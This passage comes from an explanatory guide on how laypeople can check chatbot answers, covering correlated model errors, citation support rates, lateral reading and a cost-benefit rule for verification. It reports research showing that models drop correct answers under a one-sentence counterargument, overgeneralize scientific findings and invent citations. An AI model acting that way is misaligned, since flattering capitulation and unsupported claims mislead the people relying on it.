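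Now suppose that each model is still right 80% of the time, but the two often make the same mistakes. Both are right in 75% of cases, and both give the same wrong answer in 12%. When they agree, their answer is right with probability 0.75 ÷ 0.87, or about 86%.

| Of 100 questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Only one right | 32 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 12 |
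| Both wrong, different answers | 3 | 3 |
| First model right when they agree | 98.5% | 86% |
| First model right when they disagree | 46% | 38% |

In the overlapping case, agreement raises the user's confidence in the first answer only from 80% to 86%, while disagreement lowers it to 38%. If a question has a single right answer, two different answers prove that at least one model is wrong. Matching answers can still both be wrong, so the comparison would miss 12 of the first model's 20 errors if the errors overlap, and only one if they are independent.

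Real models are closer to the overlapping case, since different models often choose the same wrong option, as described earlier. The exact figure will vary with the subject. Two models are probably more likely to repeat the same popular myth than to invent the same telephone number.

Researchers are also trying to check a model's answer with a second model that doesn't answer the question itself. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes measuring how improbable the first model's words are according to the second model. The method is meant to catch errors that the first model's own probabilities can't reveal because it makes them with full confidence. Ordinary chatbots don't show users this measure.

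A user checking an answer with a second chatbot should choose one that runs on a model from a different company, because models from the same company tend to share more errors. Chatbots with different names may run on the same model. The user should ask the second chatbot the original question without including the first one's answer, because it might simply agree with that answer.

### When the answers differ

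Different answers don't always conflict. One may be for a British bathroom and the other for an American one, or one may cover only the paint and the other the whole job. Estimates of renovation prices also vary between runs, and two overlapping ranges may both be reasonable. It helps to ask each chatbot to list the assumptions behind its answer, then add the missing details to the question and ask both again in new chats.

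If the answers still differ, pasting one chatbot's argument into the other is a poor way to settle it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions and, after they answered correctly, showed them an argument for a wrong option. With reasoning turned off, the models changed between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 changed 23.4%. On average, one-sentence arguments worked about as well as ten-sentence ones. The second chatbot may therefore change its answer only because it was given an argument, even if its original answer was right.

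Taking the most common answer from several chats is better than picking the one that sounds best, but it can't correct an error that most of the chats share. A source that states the disputed fact is more useful. Tran gave four open models a retrieved sentence after each had repeated a wrong answer. The models corrected 90 of 111 errors when the sentence contained the right answer, and only 20 of 330 when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also made some models abandon correct answers. For the boiler, the useful source is the line in the manufacturer's manual that lists code 47, while a general page about drains could make the next answer worse.

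The householder doesn't know what the code means until they find that line, no matter how many of the chats named the drain. If the answers disagree about whether the boiler is safe to run, it should stay off while the householder checks.

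## Citations and checks outside the chatbot

Someone who wants to know what code 47 on their boiler means needs the manual for that model, and a chatbot with web search will often supply a link. The link may be dead, or it may lead to a page that doesn't mention code 47, a shop's guess at the meaning, or the manual for a different boiler. A citation is useful only if the page exists, supports the claim, is reliable, and applies to the user's situation.

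### Does the page exist?

Models sometimes invent references, as GPT-5.1 did with about 7% of its court citations in the test described earlier. Citations to missing pages seem much rarer when a search engine supplies the links. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the pages cited in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They got text from more than 99% of the pages they tried, excluding social media.

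A working link can still lead to the wrong page. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a Radio France program but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper. The video contained none of the information in the answer.

### Does the page support the claim?

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%.

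The true rate is probably lower. Weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them, and the researchers could not read social media posts or videos. If those posts and videos supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%.

Health questions produced a much worse result in September 2026. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 questions from HealthBench to Google and used software to compare each cited statement with its sources. After correcting for the software being stricter than human coders, they estimated that the sources supported 57% of the cited statements (95% confidence interval: 45% to 69%). A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's overview included advice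 to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of four chatbots. They found significant sourcing problems, such as giving no source at all, in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

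| | Questions | How support was judged | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, spring 2026 | Each claim against every page in the overview | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Each cited statement against the pages cited for it | About 43% of cited statements |
| EBU and BBC | News, mid-2025 | A journalist's rating of the whole answer | 31% of answers |

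These rates use different units, so they can't show which product cites best. Xu's method was more lenient than Agnoli's, because a claim passed if any page in the overview supported it. That may explain part of the gap on health, where Xu found support for 95% of claims, though the sample was only 74 overviews. The HealthBench questions were also longer and harder than most searches.

The news figures are 18 months old. The BBC's own two rounds of testing suggest that chatbots were improving, since the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. No later joint round seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July.

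An answer with well-supported statements is not necessarily better. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found almost no correlation between those scores and the share of supported statements (ρ = 0.01). Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. The model may have written some answers from stored knowledge and then found pages to cite, though the study couldn't test this.

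The correlation is across whole overviews, so an unsupported sentence could still be more likely to be false than a supported one. Errors in the automatic grading would also have made any real relationship look weaker. But a reader who confirms that a page supports a claim learns only where the claim came from, and the page may be wrong.

### Claims that are broader than their source

A source may support only part of a claim. For example, a trial might find that a tablet reduced knee pain in 60 men over six weeks. The claim "The tablet relieves knee pain" omits the patients' sex and the length of the trial, and its present tense turns a past result into a general statement. A reader who glances at the trial will probably think the citation is fine.

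In a 2025 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models tended to generalize more broadly than the originals, even when told to be accurate. They wrote in the abstract that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalizations. That phrase refers to an odds ratio of 4.85, which is easy to misread as meaning nearly five times as often. If people overgeneralized in 20% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 55%, which is less than three times as often.

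Citation checks can miss such claims. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even if the pages backed it only in less specific terms, as they did for 4.4% of claims. One overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., but the page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony.

Organizations also overstate their own findings. On its page for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU says AI "routinely misrepresents news content" on every platform tested. The study found significant problems in 30% of Perplexity's answers and 76% of Gemini's, but many of these were missing or faulty sources rather than misreported news.

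A reader can check for an overbroad claim by comparing the answer with the source on who or what the researchers studied, how many, when, and what they counted.

### Is the page reliable, and does it apply?

Findings differ on whether AI search picks better pages than ordinary search. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using ratings by experts and the public. Pages cited in AI overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results of the same search. But the top three results, which are all that many people look at, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. About 14% of the overviews' citations were to social media or video platforms.

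Agnoli and colleagues found that, for health questions, the overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer hospitals and government services than Google's top five results did. The differences in quality were small. Popular Science mentions a March 2026 study in which 71.4% of the sources GPT-5 cited were reliable according to a database of media ratings. The remaining sources could still be right about a particular fact.

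Not everything a reputable publisher puts out is a reliable source. Gemini, for example, cited a satirical Radio France program and repeated one of its jokes as evidence.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a cited page is true but irrelevant to the person asking. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closest. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analyzed the answers to 22 of those questions. Several chatbots presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A tenant in Scotland could follow the link in such an answer to a genuine government page about England and find that it supports the whole answer, even though the rules don't apply to them.

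### How people check

Most people probably don't open the links. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

People also check information differently when they use AI. For *Who says that's true?*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari of the Technion in Israel asked 30 people with varied educational backgrounds to resolve everyday dilemmas about science, health and food, using both Google and generative AI. With AI, many participants stopped comparing several sources themselves and instead checked whether the chatbot had accurately represented the sources it selected. They often accepted a familiar website name without asking who had written the page. Almost nobody asked the chatbot for evidence or why it had picked those sources.

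Checking only the sources a chatbot cites can show whether they support the claim, but it can't reveal a better page that the search missed. A sample of thirty people is enough to identify such habits, but too small to measure how common they are.

Opening a source seems to affect which answers people accept. In a pilot study with six participants, Sohn, Hong and Park attached either a relevant or an irrelevant page to each answer (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*). Participants who opened the page accepted 58% of the answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an irrelevant one. However, half the answers in each group were correct, so rejecting an answer because its source was irrelevant often meant rejecting a correct one.

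The figures are also odd. Taken at face value, they imply that people who did not open the page accepted nearly all the answers with irrelevant sources but only about 62% of those with relevant ones. With only six participants, the result is at most weak evidence.

### An experiment that tracked people's browsing

The most detailed evidence on checking comes from Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One question was which animals, other than primates, were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot chose Asian elephants, which passed the test later and became more famous for it.

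The researchers randomly gave each participant either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Both gave the same facts. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Whether people checked answers varied mainly from person to person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Which question they were answering made practically no difference. People checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, apparently because they couldn't tell which answers needed checking.

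The table converts the published results to odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For trust and page visits, the odds ratios compare people one standard deviation apart, which is a fairly typical gap.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | Opened an ordinary web page | 0.07 |
| Chatbot right instead of wrong | Participant's answer was right | 7.8 |
| More AI pages visited | Participant's answer was right | 1.22 |
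| More ordinary pages visited | Participant's answer was right | 0.97 (no clear effect) |
| Warm instead of neutral chatbot | Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.1 |
| Warm instead of neutral chatbot | Right although the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 (no clear effect) |

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary web page. If someone had a 50% chance of opening one, a person one standard deviation more trusting would have about a 6% chance. But the researchers measured trust after the quiz, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes.

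Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but participants with the warm chatbot did not get significantly fewer of those questions right. The evidence for the effect on agreement is modest (p = 0.03), given how many effects the researchers tested.

Visiting other AI tools, including chatbots and AI search summaries, predicted more right answers, while visiting ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool could be a good strategy. But this is a correlation. Participants chose where to look, and people who consult a second AI tool may differ in other ways. The researchers found that people who used more AI pages on average were more accurate (an odds ratio of about 1.3), but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used more of them than usual. This pattern is better explained by differences between people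 than by a benefit from each check.

The advantage also appeared mainly when the first chatbot was already right, which is when people needed it least. In those cases, visiting more AI pages was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a right answer. When the first chatbot was wrong, the odds ratio was only 1.12, which could easily be due to chance. A second AI tool may have reassured people about right answers without helping them correct wrong ones.

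The six trivia questions put web search at a disadvantage because the researchers picked questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. The count of web pages also includes glances at a page of search results, which barely qualify as checking. Both differ from looking up a fault code in a manual, where one page gives the answer. People willing to install a tracking extension may also behave differently from everyone else.

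### When searching makes things worse

Searching online can also strengthen a false belief. In five experiments published in *Nature* in 2024, Aslett and colleagues asked people to judge whether news articles were true. Searching to evaluate false or misleading articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true, according to Yazan and colleagues' summary.

The effect occurred mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. A false story may use a phrase that hardly anyone else uses, so searching for that phrase finds mostly sites that repeat the story. Researchers call this lack of good information a "data void". Copying the article's headline into the search box tends to bring up these sites. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to get unreliable results.

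The experiments tested news articles, not chatbots' answers, and they don't show that searching is generally harmful. But a chatbot's user can make the same mistake by pasting a suspicious sentence into a search engine. A search for "bixonimania blue light", which includes the name of the invented eye condition, may return pages that present the condition as real. A search for "causes of discolored eyelids" is more likely to lead to a hospital's website. For the boiler additive, "do boiler additives reduce gas bills" is a better search than the brand name.

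### Lateral reading

When professional fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar site, they soon leave it and open new tabs to find what other people have written about the organization behind it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford called this "lateral reading", as opposed to reading down the page. They watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and judged it by its design, references or official-sounding name, all of which the site's owner controls. The fact-checkers reached sounder conclusions in less time.

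People can learn the habit fairly quickly. In a field study published in 2022, Wineburg and colleagues tested six lessons on about 500 high-school students in one American school district. Students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. This is better evidence than the comparison of experts and students, because fact-checkers could differ from students in many ways besides how they read. However, the study measured performance on test tasks, none of which involved chatbots' answers.

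In the boiler example, lateral reading means searching for the repair site's name instead of studying its "About us" page. If the site belongs to a company that sells replacement fans, its opinion that code 47 means a failed fan deserves less weight. Other sites that agree add little evidence if they copied the same text.

Lateral reading doesn't show whether a page supports the claim or applies to the user. For example, a user could confirm that a manufacturer's website is genuine but still be looking at the wrong manual.

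### One claim traced to its source

Suppose a user asks how reliable AI search is, and the chatbot replies, "A 2026 study found that 11% of Google's AI Overviews aren't supported by their sources," and links to an article in Popular Science.

The link works, and the article does report that "11 percent of results" lacked support from their citations. It also discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which matters little for a finding about Google. Popular Science is a well-known magazine, but it didn't do the research, so the figure still needs to be traced to the original source.

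The article gives the month of the study, its subject and its main figure, which are enough for a search. These details match the paper by Xu and colleagues, but its abstract says that 11.0% of *claims* were unsupported, not 11% of results. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so many overviews could include an unsupported claim even though most claims were supported. Someone who believed the chatbot would expect most overviews to be fully supported, but only 42% had support for every claim.

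Popular Science also makes a second mistake. It applies the researchers' remark that readers have "no way to detect" the failure to the whole 11%, but in the paper's results section, that remark is about the 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicts.

The user still has to judge whether the finding applies to their question. The researchers tested Google's overviews, not ChatGPT or Claude. They used trending searches from the United States, and 37% of the overviews they collected were about sports. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how reliably a chatbot would answer a question on tenancy law.

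An accurate version of the answer would be: "In spring 2026, researchers found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews for trending American searches lacked support in the cited pages they could read." Those claims weren't necessarily false, because a true claim counts as unsupported if none of those pages mentions it.

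## Deciding how much checking an answer needs

Tracing the 11% figure to its source took a search, two documents and a careful comparison. Nobody can do that for every answer, so users have to decide which answers to check and how thoroughly.

### What a check is worth

A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches the error, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check in money and time. The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average.

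Suppose a chatbot gives a drying time for a paint. If *p* is 0.1, *d* is 0.8 and a spoiled second coat would cost £20, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × £20 = £1.60. That justifies reading the back of the tin but not a trip to the shop. Now suppose the chatbot explains how to seal a gas fitting. Even if *p* is only 0.02, a leak could cost £50,000, so a check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × £50,000 = £800, much more than an engineer's visit normally costs.

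These numbers are illustrative, and users seldom know *p*. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people using an ordinary chatbot did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. When the interface showed how uncertain each answer was as a whole, they reported searching the web for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones.

A user often needs to know only whether *p* is above the break-even point, *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). If the engineer charges £100, the visit is worthwhile when the chatbot gets more than one in 400 answers wrong (0.25%). Few people could be confident that it is wrong less often than that.

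The rule suits losses that people can recover from, because these average out over many decisions. The loss from a gas explosion does not, and the £50,000 figure leaves out the possibility that somebody dies. If a mistake could kill or injure someone, or make them lose their home, the size of the loss should determine how much checking to do, however small *p* seems.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants said they checked answers more when an error would have worse consequences. One participant also checked more when an answer seemed illogical or was hard to judge from personal knowledge. But when participants did not check, it seemed to be mostly because they lacked the expertise.

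### When another check adds little

A check has no value if its result can't change the decision. A householder who will call the engineer regardless of what a second chatbot says has no reason to consult it. Language models themselves often choose checks that aren't worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it, and skipping the test was the best choice in 32. In one of those 32, six of the seven models paid 0.30 units for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

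A second check helps only by catching errors that the first one would miss. Raising *d* from 0.8 to 0.95 is worth another £150 for the gas fitting but only 30p for the paint. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents. It also points out that a check removes only errors already present in the material being checked. For example, someone who confirms the instructions for a repair can still carry them out badly.

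Checks can also flag right answers as wrong. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and a check flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 16 wrong ones and 98 right ones, so only 14% of its warnings are correct. If half the answers were wrong, 89% of its warnings would be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, concludes for this reason that checking with a language model is useful mainly where false citations are common or a person reviews the flagged citations.

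Several easy checks of details can work better than one check of the whole answer, according to a mathematical analysis in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Suppose a wrong answer passes a check of one detail 40% of the time and a right answer passes 95% of the time. About 6% of wrong answers and 86% of right ones would pass three independent checks. With six checks, the figures would fall to about 0.4% and 74%, so adding checks also rejects more right answers. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks. For the boiler calculation, the method would mean checking the gas price, the yearly use and the division separately instead of judging whether the total looks right.

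### Goldman's problem of the novice and the experts

Estimating *p* is hard because a lay user can't judge the content of the answer. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses an older form of this problem, in which a novice must choose between two experts who disagree. A householder faces it when a chatbot attributes a boiler fault to the fan and a retired plumber attributes it to the drain. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

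When two experts disagree, a novice who can't follow their arguments may still notice that one answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, but warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression. The sign is especially unreliable with a chatbot, which can reply fluently to almost any objection. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, adds that people who write like experts have usually learned something about the subject, whereas models learn to imitate the style whether or not the content is right.

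Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement helps only if the second is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Dividing the probability of agreement when the first is right by the probability when the first is wrong gives the factor by which agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right. A guru's followers agree with the guru in both cases, so the factor is 1 and their agreement adds nothing. In the earlier example of two models with overlapping errors, the second agreed with 94% of the first's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so the factor is only about 1.6.

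Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions doesn't always hold. A follower who is good at choosing whom to follow may be an exception, because that choice is itself some evidence, but a website that copies the top search result makes no such choice.

Experts appraise other experts partly through degrees and licenses. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are test scores, which are better evidence of a model's average performance than of whether one answer is right. A perfect score on medical exam questions does not show that the model will ask a vomiting patient about diabetes. Goldman also argues that people trained by proven experts are probably experts too, but new versions of a chatbot do not reliably keep the strengths of older ones. GPT-5.1, for example, invented court citations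 more often than the best ChatGPT release of 2024.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer-drug research, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot's operator may have products to sell, and so may the publishers of the pages it retrieves.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice can often judge a prediction afterwards. Few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Likewise, an owner who can't assess advice about repairing an air conditioner can see whether the machine works after the repair.

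A user can keep such a record for a chatbot, but it needs many answers to be strong evidence. A chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time will get 20 independent questions right in a row about 5% of the time. If reading the tin costs £1 of someone's time, checking the answer about the paint breaks even at an error rate of about 6%, and 47 correct answers in a row would be fairly good evidence that the chatbot's error rate is lower than that. The gas fitting would require about 1,200 correct answers in a row.

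The questions would also have to be similar. In 2023 Magnus found that ChatGPT explained a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well but misdescribed a closely related, obscure thesis. And users may never notice some mistakes, such as a badly placed bathroom socket.

### Trust or reliance

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine is something people can trust at all. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, separates trust in a person, who can betray it, from trust in an object such as a parachute, which can only disappoint. He argues that trusting a person as a source of information requires at least that the person believes what they say. In his view, generative AI doesn't understand its own output and so can't believe it.

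Pritchard thinks that generative AI is also untrustworthy, even though it is usually right. He calls a success "unsafe" if it could easily have been a failure, as when a parachute opens on 99% of jumps but comes close to failing on every one. He argues that a chatbot's true answers are unsafe because the process that produces them can easily produce invented ones. Somebody who believes an answer only because a chatbot gave it therefore doesn't have knowledge, although somebody who checks it can.

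This argument seems stronger for some questions than others. A model that learned the name of a capital city from thousands of pages could not easily have given a different answer, but its answer about an obscure fault code may change from chat to chat. Pritchard also treats models' readiness to retract false statements as a sign that they are indifferent to truth. That fits models that abandon right and wrong answers alike, but some newer models recalculate when challenged and usually correct their errors.

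Magnus reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument and asks why anyone who consults other sources should also use the chatbot. One reason is that finding a possible answer is often harder than checking it. A householder who has never heard of a condensate trap wouldn't know to look it up in the manual.

Others define trust without referring to beliefs or motives. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose basing trust on what AI systems demonstrably do, including whether people can test their claims and prove them wrong. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a property of reliance, and a person who relies on a system with little monitoring trusts it a lot. On this view, asking whether to trust a chatbot largely means asking how little one can safely check,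 which the checking rule addresses.

### Matching the check to the error

The value of *d* depends on the kind of error, because a check that catches one kind may miss another completely.

| Cause of the error | A check that can catch it | A check that is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The model guessed at a fact it did not learn | Asking again in new chats, then reading the manual or label | Judging how sure the answer sounds |
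| The fact changed after training | The official page, with its date | Asking again without a web search |
| The user left out a decisive detail | Asking what would change the answer, or seeing a professional who asks questions | Opening the cited page, which may be right for somebody else |
| Sources disagree | Comparing their dates, countries and publishers | Opening only the page that the chatbot chose |
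| Many sources share a falsehood | Tracing the claim to its origin, or testing it | Counting websites or asking a second chatbot |
| The model made a slip in reasoning | Redoing the sum or comparing the figures with the conclusion | Confirming that the sources exist |
| The answer omits a warning | Reading a leaflet or official guide on the whole subject | Checking each sentence of the answer |

The table describes what each check could catch in principle. No single experiment has compared all of them on the same errors.

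Suppose a chatbot blames a damp patch on a bedroom wall on water rising from the ground and recommends a chemical treatment costing £2,000. A sensible order of steps would be:

1. **State the facts of the case.** The owner describes where the patch is, when it appeared, whether it grows after rain, and which floor the room is on. Rising damp is an unlikely explanation upstairs.
2. **Note which errors are likely.** The first answer may have lacked a decisive detail. Companies that sell the treatment also have a reason to publish pages that recommend it.
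3. **Choose a check that can detect those errors.** A second chatbot may have learned from the same pages. A guide from an organization that sells no damp treatments is a better choice.
4. **Try a cheap, reversible test first.** The owner can dry the wall, tape a square of foil to it and look again after a few days. Water on the room side suggests condensation, while water behind the foil suggests moisture in the wall. Neither result is conclusive, but the test costs almost nothing and does no harm.
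5. **Decide when to ask a professional.** An independent surveyor is worth paying before the owner spends £2,000. If the patch is near a socket, the owner should call an electrician without waiting for the foil.

Step 4 applies only when a failed test is harmless. It doesn't cover trying a gas fitting to see whether it leaks or stopping a prescribed medicine, because neither test is reversible. The user should also consult a professional first if the law requires one, if the answer depends on an examination or measurement that the user can't make safely, or if a legal deadline would pass before the user discovered a mistake.

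### The cost of too much doubt

Checking every answer is also a mistake. Someone who asks ten questions a day and spends five minutes checking each answer loses nearly six hours a week. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that most research on checking concerns high-stakes fields and that the accumulated burden of routine checks has received less attention. That burden is probably heaviest for people whose language or region appears less in the training text, because they have more errors to look for.

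Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. To check its readings, Bob studies the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He accepts the correct readings and rejects the wrong ones, but his colleagues do this just as well with far less effort.

Underreliance, the rejection of right answers, can cause harm beyond wasted time. The simulated user in *PA-User* (2026) can accept, verify or discard an answer, and many real users discard answers without checking them. Whether that is wise depends on what they do instead. Suppose the chatbot's advice is wrong 10% of the time, a friend's guess is wrong 30% of the time, and a mistake costs £200. Following the friend instead of the chatbot costs an extra £40 on average.

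In the NOHARM test, recommending nothing was riskier than following any of the models. But in the Oxford trial, people who used their normal sources chose the right action about as often as those who used a chatbot. So someone with a good health website may lose little by ignoring a chatbot, while someone with no other source could lose a great deal. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm people suffer by rejecting correct answers from chatbots.

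The loss also depends on what the answer recommends. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain that they can wait until Monday, a mistake could be fatal, so they should seek medical help anyway. If it tells them to call an ambulance, they should call at once, because delaying to check could do far more harm than an unnecessary call.
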